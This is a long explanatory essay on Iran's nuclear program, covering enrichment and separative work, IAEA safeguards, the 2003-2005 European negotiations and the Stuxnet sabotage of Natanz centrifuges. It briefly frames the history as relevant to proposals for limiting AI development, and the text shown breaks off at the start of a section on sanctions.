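# Sabotage, sanctions and negotiation over Iran's nuclear program, and what they suggest for limits on AI

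## How uranium enrichment is inspected, and how Iran's program came to light

Iran's nuclear program consists of uranium mines, conversion and enrichment plants, research reactors and a power station. Iranian governments say it is entirely peaceful, but the United States, Israel and several European states have long suspected that it is also meant to give Iran the option to build a bomb. The program began in the 1950s under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi with American help. It stalled after the 1979 revolution and resumed, partly in secret, during the 1980s war with Iraq. In 2002 an opposition group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in central Iran, and the dispute over that plant and later ones has continued ever since.

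From about 2006, outside powers tried to restrain the program through sabotage, killings of scientists, sanctions and threats of war, while some also negotiated. The talks produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, which limited enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left it in 2018. Air strikes hit the enrichment sites in June 2025, a wider war followed in 2026, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. This history is relevant to AI because some proposals for restraining its development also pair threats of sabotage with limits that outsiders could check.

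### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Uranium-235 splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90. The IAEA (2022), the UN-linked agency in Vienna that inspects nuclear sites, defines highly enriched uranium in its *Safeguards Glossary* as 20 per cent uranium-235 or more. The agency treats it as material that a state could put into a weapon without enriching it further.

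To enrich uranium, chemists first turn it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tall, thin cylinder at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which carry uranium-238, move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together in a cascade, sending the richer gas up to the next stage and the poorer gas back down. Iran based its first model, the IR-1, on designs it secretly bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Inspection is complicated because machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator feeds the product back in or rearranges the pipes.

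The effort involved has its own unit. The physicist Paul Dirac worked out in 1941 how to assign a "value" to a quantity of partly separated gas, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* defines a centrifuge's performance as the net value that it adds to the gas passing through. The sum for a whole enrichment task is its separative work, measured in separative work units (SWU). The unit has the dimension of mass, one SWU being one kilogram of separative work, and SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* warns against mistaking it for a unit of energy. Lecture notes from MIT explain why engineers care about it: in an ideal cascade the separative work is proportional to the total flow of gas, which is in turn proportional to the energy and capital that the job needs. The formula is

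$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$$

Here $P$, $W$ and $F$ are the masses of product, waste and feed, and each $x$ is the corresponding share of uranium-235. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so $F = P + W$ and $F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$. The operator chooses the waste assay $x_W$, the share of uranium-235 left in the waste. A lower waste assay requires less feed but more separative work.

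27.8 kg of 90 per cent uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. By mass balance, making it from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaving 0.3 per cent in the waste requires about 6,060 kg of feed and produces about 6,035 kg of waste. The value $V$ is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each unrounded value by its mass gives roughly 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 SWU, or about 5,400.

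If the feed is instead uranium already at 60 per cent, which Iran began to make in 2021, and the waste leaves at 20 per cent, the feed shrinks to 48.6 kg and the waste to 20.8 kg. The sum becomes 49 + 17 − 4, or about 60 SWU. The table adds a case in between, calculated the same way, that starts from reactor fuel at 5 per cent and leaves natural uranium as the waste.

| Starting uranium | Waste assay | Feed needed | Separative work |
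|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU |
| Reactor fuel, 5 per cent | 0.711 per cent | 578 kg | 1,200 SWU |
| 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 49 kg | 62 SWU |

The work drops so sharply because most of it goes into removing uranium-238 at the early stages. A plant that starts from natural uranium has to remove some six tonnes of it to obtain 25 kg of uranium-235, and by 60 per cent enrichment nearly all of that has been removed. Making the 48.6 kg of 60 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 6,100 SWU, so the last step to weapons grade is only about 1 per cent of the total. (The total exceeds 5,360 SWU because this route discards uranium at 20 per cent.) A limit on the level of enrichment and a limit on the stockpile therefore serve different purposes, and a state that keeps to neither can do most of the enrichment work for a bomb without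 ever making weapons-grade uranium.

Analysts use these quantities to estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A plant supplying 5,000 SWU a year, a round number for illustration, would need about 13 months starting from natural uranium, about three months from 5 per cent fuel, and four or five days from 60 per cent uranium. Real operators would lose some time rearranging cascades and some material in the pipes.

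Breakout time does not include the time needed to build the bomb. The nearest IAEA concept, conversion time, covers part of that work. The agency estimates that a state would need one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal components, or seven to ten days if it already had the metal. Both estimates assume that the state already has the workshops, tested processes and non-nuclear parts it needs. A state without these would need longer, and outsiders can't estimate how much longer with much confidence.

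The figure of 25 kg is also an IAEA convention. The agency calls it a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in manufacture and is not a critical mass. The figure is 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 per cent, and 8 kg of total plutonium for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the physicist Ed Lyman, who traces both uranium figures to the first safeguards glossary, from 1980, and describes the quantity as roughly enough for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb.

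Some critics think the 25 kg figure is far too high. Analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the values for weapons-usable material technically indefensible. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they repeat their proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight. If they are right, the natural-uranium case above needs only about 670 SWU, and every published breakout time is too long. The dispute is partly about how skilled the bomb-maker is, since a more sophisticated design needs less material. The 25 kg figure is best read as a yardstick for planning inspections, and is a poor guide to how little material a skilled weapons team would need.

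### What inspectors may look at

The legal basis for inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. All other members must not make or acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article IV does not mention enrichment. Iran reads it as covering enrichment, American governments have generally disagreed, and the dispute has been part of every negotiation since 2003.

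Each non-nuclear-weapon member then concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's came into force on 15 May 1974. The state declares all its nuclear material and supplies the design of each plant. Inspectors check the state's records against their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras, and wipe surfaces to collect particles that show what a plant has actually processed. They look for missing declared material, undeclared production inside declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Much of this depends on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been. If the record breaks, inspectors can later count what is there but struggle to establish whether anything is missing. The IAEA aims for credible assurance rather than certainty, and it expects the risk of early detection to deter states from cheating.

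The agreement covers hidden as well as declared material, but inspectors spent their time at declared sites because it gave them few means of looking elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a large clandestine weapons program in Iraq, which was formally a treaty member in good standing. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it reports on its whole fuel cycle, including uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards leave out. It also admits inspectors at short notice and lets them take environmental samples at places it has not declared. The IAEA will draw its strongest finding, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only if the state has both the agreement and the protocol in force. Iran signed a protocol but never ratified it. A 2026 analysis by the Stimson Center, a research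 institute in Washington, treats this as the central gap for any new agreement, on the grounds that the greatest danger has come from what states conceal.

### Natanz and the weapons project

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The work at Arak involved heavy water, a material used in some reactors. IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003 and found a pilot enrichment plant under construction and underground halls meant for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

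Building Natanz in secret was not, by itself, a clear breach. Under the original reporting rule, Code 3.1, a state had to give design information only 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant. The IAEA board changed the rule in 1992 to require notice as soon as a state decides to build, but the change took effect state by state, through exchanges of letters, and Iran accepted it only in February 2003. Iran did breach the rules by importing uranium in 1991 without reporting it and by testing centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran, both of which it admitted during 2003. The safeguards system failed both because its rules let a state lawfully hide a large plant for years and because its inspectors missed the smaller, unlawful work.

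A more serious suspicion was that Iran had worked on a nuclear bomb. The fullest public account is the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). According to information the agency gathered, military-linked work began in the late 1980s at a Physics Research Centre, and in the early 2000s the engineer Mohsen Fakhrizadeh brought it together under the Amad Plan. The same information indicated that Iran halted the plan in late 2003, recorded the results, and cleaned or disposed of equipment to leave little evidence of the work.

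The agency examined twelve areas of work. It assessed that Iran had developed fast, precisely timed detonators, and a system for setting off explosives at many points at once, with characteristics relevant to a nuclear device. The agency also had documents about fitting a spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile. It assessed that Iranian researchers had modeled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. It found no sign of a hidden fuel cycle beyond what Iran had by then declared. Yukiya Amano, the director general, told the IAEA board that the work had been a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place afterward. He said the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills, and that there were no credible indications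 of it after 2009.

In August 2015 Iran told the IAEA that it had never had a coordinated program to develop a nuclear explosive, and specifically that there had been no Amad Plan. It said its work on detonators was for explosives safety, and later that it was for oil drilling. The IAEA agreed that such detonators have growing civilian and conventional military uses, but noted that the accidents Iran first listed to explain the work did not match its dates. Iran did confirm a significant part of what the agency knew about the organizations involved.

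The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a chamber for explosive tests in a building at the Parchin military complex, and first asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then showed workers demolishing nearby structures and scraping the ground. When the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, entered the building in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Samples did not support Iran's claim that it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives. The agency concluded that the demolition and scraping had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

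Much of this evidence came from the intelligence services of member states, some of them hostile to Iran, and the IAEA could not publish the originals. But the agency found the material consistent across independent sources in its names, dates and technical content. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, interpreted the findings more starkly than Amano had, as showing a coordinated program to develop a weapon, with some work continuing into 2009.

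In January 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive from a Tehran warehouse, which strengthened the case that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. According to Israel's government, the papers showed a plan for five warheads of ten kilotons each. Experts who studied the papers disagreed over how much they added to what the IAEA had already reported. It now looks well established that Iran had a weapons project before 2004, and its flat denial is hard to believe. It is less certain how close the project came to a working design.

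Most of this work needed no nuclear material, which is what safeguards are designed to track. Inspectors cannot detect computer modeling of an implosion by weighing uranium. The IAEA learned of Amad mainly from intelligence that governments shared, and it needed Iran's cooperation to check that intelligence.

### Why Iran stopped, and what a threat needs

In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in late 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the autumn of 2003, the same date the IAEA reached. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's undeclared work was exposed. Others give more credit to the American invasion of Iraq that March, which put a large army on Iran's border a few months before the decision. Both pressures were present at once, and Iran, which denies that it had a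 weapons program, has never explained the choice. The timing suggests that some form of pressure worked.

Pressure of this sort is coercion, the use of threats or limited harm to make another state stop or change what it is doing. Coercion also requires assurance, an explicit or implied promise that the threatened harm will not follow if the target complies. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966), an order to halt or be shot works only if the person who halts can expect not to be shot. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats against nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, collects estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. He blames what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable, such as moving forces into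 range or widening sanctions, also make the promise of restraint less believable.

Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after it gives way. It may face several demands, so yielding on one leaves the others in force. It may face several adversaries, and one can strike after another has settled. And a concession may reveal past misconduct that invites new threats. All three applied to Iran in 2003. Washington objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups as well as to its centrifuges. Britain, France and Germany, the E3, could offer trade but could not bind the United States or Israel. And each disclosure to the IAEA produced further questions. Pauly argues that a target needs some assurance that giving way will end the punishment, but the assurance need not be perfect, because a target facing severe enough harm will gamble on a doubtful promise.

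### The suspensions of 2003 and 2004

On 21 October 2003 the foreign ministers of the E3 went to Tehran, where Iran promised them it would suspend uranium enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. Iran signed in December and applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006. As a result, in April 2004 Iran declared the Gchine uranium mine, which the agency had worried might supply undeclared work. The suspension lasted less than a year.

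Iran had agreed to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities. It thought it could still make centrifuge parts and produce uranium hexafluoride, as long as it did not enrich the gas, but the Europeans thought that both were forbidden. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026), James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the phrase a diplomatic fudge and argues that the disagreement it hid destroyed the agreement.

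The E3 tried again in Paris in November 2004. This time the text defined the suspended activities in more detail, but it was vague about what would follow. The two sides were to negotiate a long-term arrangement with "objective guarantees" that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment for good, while Iran meant to keep enrichment and offer inspections and limits as the guarantee. In August 2005 Iran rejected an offer based on the European interpretation and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

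Acton's diagnosis fits the texts well, and the JCPOA offers a contrasting case. Its 159 pages spelled out limits, inspections and benefits, and American intelligence still found Iran in compliance in 2018. But the events of 2004 give some reason for doubt. In February the parties fixed the wording, and Iran agreed to stop making centrifuge components and assembling machines. It resumed that work in the summer anyway, complaining that the Europeans had not persuaded the IAEA board to close Iran's file, as Tehran believed they had promised.

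A rival explanation is that the two sides understood each other but wanted opposite things. In March 2005 Iran proposed to start with some 3,000 centrifuges under continuous inspection. The Europeans would not accept this, and Washington opposed any enrichment at all. If this explanation is right, insisting on a precise text in 2004 would have meant no agreement. Acton partly concedes this when he writes that negotiators "buried their disagreements in imprecision", and when he recommends precision even if that means a more permissive deal. The JCPOA was precise, but it also allowed Iran to enrich, so comparing it with the earlier talks cannot show which change mattered more. It would be too strong to say that wording alone sank those talks. Permission to enrich was probably the larger change, and it made exact drafting possible.

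Another explanation is that Iran never meant the pause to last. Hassan Rouhani, who led its negotiating team, later told an Iranian audience that technicians had kept installing equipment at Isfahan while he negotiated with the Europeans. Critics of the talks cite this as proof of bad faith. It also supports Acton's argument, because the 2003 wording did not rule out that work. Iran's domestic politics changed in June 2005, when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who was far more hostile to compromise, won the presidency. But the outgoing government had already decided to restart Isfahan.

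The United States took no part in the talks, and Pauly's theory would predict that this weakened them. The Europeans asked Iran to give up permanently the one asset that gave it leverage, while the United States, whose attack Iran most feared, had promised nothing in return. In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz and prepared to enrich again. On 4 February the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still visit the declared plants but no longer had the right to look beyond them.

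## Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz, 2007 to 2010

Iran started enriching uranium in the underground halls at Natanz in 2007, and by November 2009 it had installed 8,692 IR-1 centrifuges. During those years a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines, got into the equipment that controlled the centrifuges. It damaged some of them while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Security researchers found the worm in 2010 and named it Stuxnet. Reporters have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged a role.

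### How the worm damaged the machines

The IR-1 centrifuge is fragile. About 10 per cent failed each year in ordinary running, according to PBS (2011), and Iran built new ones faster than the old ones broke. It also designed the plant to keep running when machines failed. The fullest technical account is Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, by a German specialist in industrial control systems who worked from the worm's code and from pictures of the plant. Each centrifuge had three fast shut-off valves. When a machine began to vibrate, the valves closed and cut it off from its cascade, and engineers replaced it while the rest kept spinning. But if several machines in one stage of the cascade shut off together, the gas had fewer places to go and the pressure rose. Iran therefore gave every stage an exhaust valve that opened above a set pressure to release excess gas.

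Langner speculates that Iranian engineers worked out this pressure control between 2003 and 2006. If so, the suspension that the Europeans negotiated gave Iran time to solve a problem that would have kept a large plant of IR-1s from running steadily.

The early version of the worm attacked this protection system. It infected controllers that each ran the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. It waited for a certain combination of conditions in the plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, and played them back in a loop to the control room and the alarm software. Meanwhile it closed the shut-off valves in the first two and last two stages of each cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Langner infers that the code also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the rising pressure registered as normal and the exhaust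 valves stayed shut. Van Dine (2017), in *After Stuxnet*, estimates that the attacks came about once a month.

If the pressure had kept rising, the gas would have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. The code tracked the state of the machines, probably through their vibration sensors, and stopped before that happened. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so they would break early, some time after the attack ended. Iranian engineers would have investigated a mass crash and found the cause fairly easily, but they already expected a steady trickle of failures.

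In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the speed of the rotors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) analyzes the speeds involved. It was published by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group that follows Iran's program. An IR-1 centrifuge is meant to turn 1,064 times a second, so its wall moves at 334 meters per second. Iran often ran its machines at 1,007 turns per second to reduce breakage. The worm was programmed to raise the speed toward 1,410 turns, or 443 meters per second at the wall, and the aluminum tube can bear only about 440 to 450 meters per second. Stress in a spinning tube grows with the square of the speed, so going from 1,064 to 1,410 turns would have raised the stress by about three quarters.

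The order lasted only 15 minutes, however, and the speed climbed by about 0.35 turns per second every second. In that time a rotor would gain some 317 turns per second, reaching between 1,324 and 1,381, depending on where it started. That is below the speed at which the tube must burst, but the rotor may still pass through a resonance, a speed at which it bends violently enough to break. About 27 days later the worm ordered the speed down toward 2 turns per second for 50 minutes and then back to normal, and after another 27 days the cycle began again. Each attack also switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators to the change.

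Langner considers this version much easier to detect than the first. The attackers had also left the old pressure code in it, disabled. If they had removed it, outsiders might never have learned of the earlier attack.

The deception also did some damage of its own. American officials told the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger that after a few failures, Iranian engineers would shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to look for sabotage, and that managers fired people. The IAEA also heard that Iran no longer trusted its instruments and had posted staff inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. These accounts appear in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012). The officials who gave them had reason to be proud of the operation and may have overstated its effects. But the disruption they describe is plausible, since a plant manager who can't tell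 a bad bearing from malicious software has to stop good machines along with bad ones.

### Who made it, and why

Analysts inferred the target from the code. The normal speed written into it matches the IR-1's, and the maximum is very close to what the IR-1's rotor can withstand. Before attacking, the worm checked for at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set motor speed, of two particular makes. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used those makes, because Iran had never told the IAEA which ones it had. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew which converters the plant used and the inspectors did not.

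The evidence that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet comes from reporting. Sanger interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials over 18 months, none of whom would be named. They described a program code-named Olympic Games, which began under George W. Bush in 2006 and continued under Barack Obama. In their account, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, built the worm with Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart. The agencies tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, which were of the same design as those at Natanz, and late in Bush's term someone laid the rubble of one on a table in the White House Situation Room. The *Washington Post* published a similar account the same week, as Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) noted. The officials may have exaggerated the results,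 but Sanger and the *Post* agree on who built the worm, and no rival account has comparable support.

Bush had few other options in 2006. European governments disagreed over how much sanctions would cost their own economies. After the false claims about Iraq's weapons, the White House had little credibility to accuse another country. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the president to consider air strikes, but several reviews concluded that these would inflame the region and might not work. For years the CIA had slipped faulty parts into Iran's supply chain, with little effect. Expectations for the worm were modest. One participant told Sanger the aim was to "throw a little sand in the gears".

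American officials also wanted the sabotage to dissuade Israel from bombing Natanz. Several of them told Sanger that the only way to convince the Israelis it was working was to involve them in every part of it. Obama told aides that if the operation failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy, because Israel might attack and start a wider war. On this account, the worm could help prevent an Israeli attack even if it barely slowed Iran's nuclear program.

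### What the inspectors counted

The best evidence of the damage comes from the IAEA, whose inspectors kept visiting Natanz and reported every quarter on the state of each cascade. Each cascade had 164 centrifuges, and Iran grouped the cascades into modules of 18. It brought the first module, A24, into service before the second, A26, and was still filling a third, A28, which enriched nothing in this period. The trouble was mainly in A26. The table shows A26's cascades, as Albright and colleagues compiled them from the IAEA's reports. The last column gives the number of centrifuges enriching across the whole plant, calculated at 164 per cascade.

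| Date | A26: enriching | A26: under vacuum, without gas | A26: out of service | Machines enriching, whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4,592 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3,936 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 3,772 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3,936 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3,772 |

A26 had 12 cascades enriching in June 2009, but something was already wrong by August, before Iran took out any machines. Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that it replaced about 1,000 machines, which implies that these had broken. At the usual failure rate of 10 per cent a year, even a plant with all 8,692 machines running would lose only about 220 in three months.

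A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses. Albright and colleagues consider this possible but odd, since it would mean Iran built its second module worse than its first and the faults took many months to appear. Iranian statements fit the Stuxnet explanation better. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said Westerners had sent a virus to its nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", though he claimed Iran had caught it in time. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation. Langner also thinks other causes could explain the 2009 problems, because no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected.

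The officials who spoke to Sanger gave a later date, saying the worm knocked out nearly 1,000 of some 5,000 spinning centrifuges in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after its discovery. The IAEA's counts show no such drop, and A26 had just one more cascade out of service in August 2010 than in May. The counts are snapshots, and Iran could have replaced broken machines between them, but they are better evidence of dates than what officials remembered when they spoke to a reporter. Most likely, the officials or Sanger moved the earlier loss to a more dramatic moment.

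Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the quarter in which the 1,000 centrifuges broke, and it held at the higher rate for months. The surviving cascades were getting more product from their gas. A follow-up by the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) tracked the ratio of product to feed by mass, which rose above 0.1 after the attack and by October 2011 had fallen back to about its level of summer 2009. By the mass balance in the previous section, a ratio of 0.1 with product at 3.5 per cent corresponds to waste at about 0.4 per cent uranium-235. Natanz was still producing far less than its designers had intended, so the worm may have held output below what it would otherwise have reached, but outside observers could not see any such loss.

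### How much time the worm cost Iran

Estimates of the delay range from two years to nothing. Sanger reported that internal Obama administration estimates put it at 18 months to two years. Other experts, some inside the government, doubted this, since by 2012 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for five or more weapons if it enriched it further. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, put the setback at fewer than three months. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, reviewed the IAEA data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and found the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

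Between August 2009 and January 2010, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell from 4,592 to 3,772, a loss of 820, or 18 per cent. If all the machines do equal work, a plant that runs 18 per cent short for a year loses about two months of production. The broken centrifuges alone therefore support an estimate like Slayton's.

The case for a two-year delay depends on counting the centrifuges that Iran had installed but was not using. In August 2010 these included 12 cascades in A26 and all 18 in A28, about 4,900 machines, which was more than the number enriching uranium. If the worm, or Iranian engineers' confusion about it, kept them idle, the setback was much larger than the number of broken centrifuges suggests. But A28 was also idle before the breakages, and Iran had struggled with the IR-1 from the beginning. The dispute depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without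 the attack, which nobody outside Iran knows. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, Barzashka allowed that growth might otherwise have been faster but insisted that "there was no setback during that period".

She also made the bolder claim that Iran came out ahead. Iran learned from the attack to guard its plants, which made the next cyberattack harder, and other governments were led to think the program was crippled while Iran quietly went on enriching. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because the IAEA published its counts every quarter and any government could read them. Her argument about timing, which Firstpost reported, is stronger. Iran was not rushing toward a bomb in 2009 or 2010. If it had been making weapons-grade uranium, a disruption of a few months might have given other countries time to act.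 A plant of 5,000 SWU a year, as in the previous section's example, needs only about three months to turn reactor fuel into material for one bomb, so a two-month delay during such a rush would matter a great deal. By attacking early, the United States and Israel used up a weapon whose value depended on surprise.

In *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* (2017), the defense analyst John Arquilla likewise describes such weapons as wasting assets and points out that Iran quadrupled its centrifuges after the attack. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium also grew nearly tenfold, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. It is hard to show that Stuxnet caused any of this growth, because Iran had planned it all along. Ahmadinejad was already talking of more than 50,000 centrifuges when he took reporters around Natanz, before the worm had done any damage.

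Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that intelligence was the largest expense. Breaking into a computer is fairly cheap, but to break a centrifuge through a computer, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers set their valves and pressures, which engineers mostly keep in their heads. Sanger's account supports this. The Americans first had to insert code that mapped the plant's controllers, wait months for it to send back data, and then build a replica of Natanz to practice on. Slayton adds that cost alone does not settle whether the operation made sense, since both sides valued the fate of Iran's program far above what the worm cost them.

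Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studied the case in 2013, reached a similar view of the effect, which he described as at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". He argued that the case contradicts the common idea that cyberweapons favor the weak, because an attack this complex needed the resources of powerful states and added only marginally to their power. He also argued that such attacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, when neither side wants open war and a hidden, limited attack looks safer than an air strike. In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, he described Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns. That is probably the fairer way to judge it, though it makes the effect of this one operation even harder to isolate.

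### The talks of 2009 and 2010, and the worm's discovery

Obama came to office offering to talk to Iran directly, while also authorizing further attacks on Natanz. In October 2009 American diplomats met in Geneva with the Iranians and the other members of the P5+1, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. Days earlier Western leaders had exposed a second Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow. The meeting produced a plan to swap Iranian uranium for reactor fuel, but Tehran soon backed away from it. The worst losses in A26 came in the three months after that. The full group did not meet Iran again until December 2010 in Geneva and January 2011 in Istanbul, and Dawn reported that both rounds failed to narrow the two sides' differences.

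No evidence has emerged that the broken centrifuges influenced any of these meetings, and it is hard to see how they could have. Thomas Schelling argued that coercion requires the target to expect the harm to stop if it complies, and Stuxnet did not meet this condition. A government can offer to lift sanctions, but it can't offer to stop an attack that it denies making, and Iran could not ask for an end to damage that it blamed, at least at first, on bad parts.

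Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, propose a way around this difficulty. In simplified form, suppose that a government values a finished program at $V$, thinks it will succeed with probability $p$, and pays a cost $c$ in sanctions that it would recover by giving up. It carries on as long as

$$pV > c$$

Sanctions raise $c$, the cost of continuing. Hidden sabotage lowers $p$, the government's estimate of its chance of success, because the government blames its own engineers for the failures. If success is worth $V = 100$ and $c = 30$, a government that puts its chances at one half will continue, but it will stop if repeated unexplained failures lower its estimate to one quarter. The attacker never has to state a demand, since the open sanctions already make it clear. The effect shrinks as the target comes to suspect sabotage and stops treating its failures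 as evidence of incompetence. If the target discounts its failures completely, the attacks gain nothing, but the attacker has to keep making them because a sudden run of success would encourage the target even more.

The firings at Natanz fit the first step of this argument. The later steps have less support, since there is no evidence that Iran's leaders lost enough faith in the program to consider giving it up. The timing also worked against the Americans. The harshest sanctions, on Iran's oil and banks, came after the summer of 2010, by which time Iran could blame its failures on an enemy.

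The worm was discovered in the summer of 2010 after a programming error let it spread from an engineer's computer to others around the world. According to Sanger, Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down. They told him that it was unclear how much Iran knew and that the worm was still doing damage, and he ordered the attacks to continue. Two more versions followed within weeks. Obama had often told aides he worried that if the United States admitted using such weapons, other states and hackers would use the admission to justify their own attacks.

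The discovery of Stuxnet showed Iran that a puzzling engineering problem was sabotage. In mid-November 2010 Natanz temporarily stopped all enrichment. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, thought the halt might be connected with the worm. Iran may have been clearing it from the controllers, but gave no reason. Ahmadinejad made his public admission about the centrifuges a week before the December talks in Geneva. In 2011 Iran announced a military cyber unit. Many experts suspect Iran of the later Shamoon virus, which severely disrupted the Saudi oil industry's data, and Arquilla sees it as a logical sequel to Stuxnet if they are right.

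The sabotage also put the inspectors in an awkward position. The IAEA's cameras at Natanz recorded wreckage and workers carting away centrifuges, and the agency's quarterly centrifuge counts let anyone, including the attackers, estimate how well the sabotage was working. Iran had accepted this monitoring to prove that it was not diverting uranium, but now had reason to think it also helped its enemies assess the damage.

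Defenders of the operation mostly argue that it bought time for the diplomacy that led to the 2015 agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece from that year, agrees but denies that the worm pushed either side to negotiate. The IAEA's figures offer little support for the claim, because Iran's stock of uranium grew throughout. The claim is stronger if the worm bought time by helping to keep Israel from attacking, which is what the American officials said they wanted. Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years. But Washington also openly opposed a strike, senior Israeli security officials had their own doubts, and harsher sanctions were on the way, so we can only guess how much the worm influenced that decision.

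## Sanctions, killings of scientists and a growing program, 2006 to 2013

In February 2006 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that every member state must apply. Over the next seven years the Council, the United States and the European Union cut Iran off from nuclear suppliers and much of the world's banking system, and reduced its oil sales by more than half. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four scientists in Tehran. Iran's program still grew, from one small cascade enriching uranium in April 2006 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by November 2013.

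| Year | Sanctions | Attacks on scientists | Nuclear program |
|---|---|---|---|
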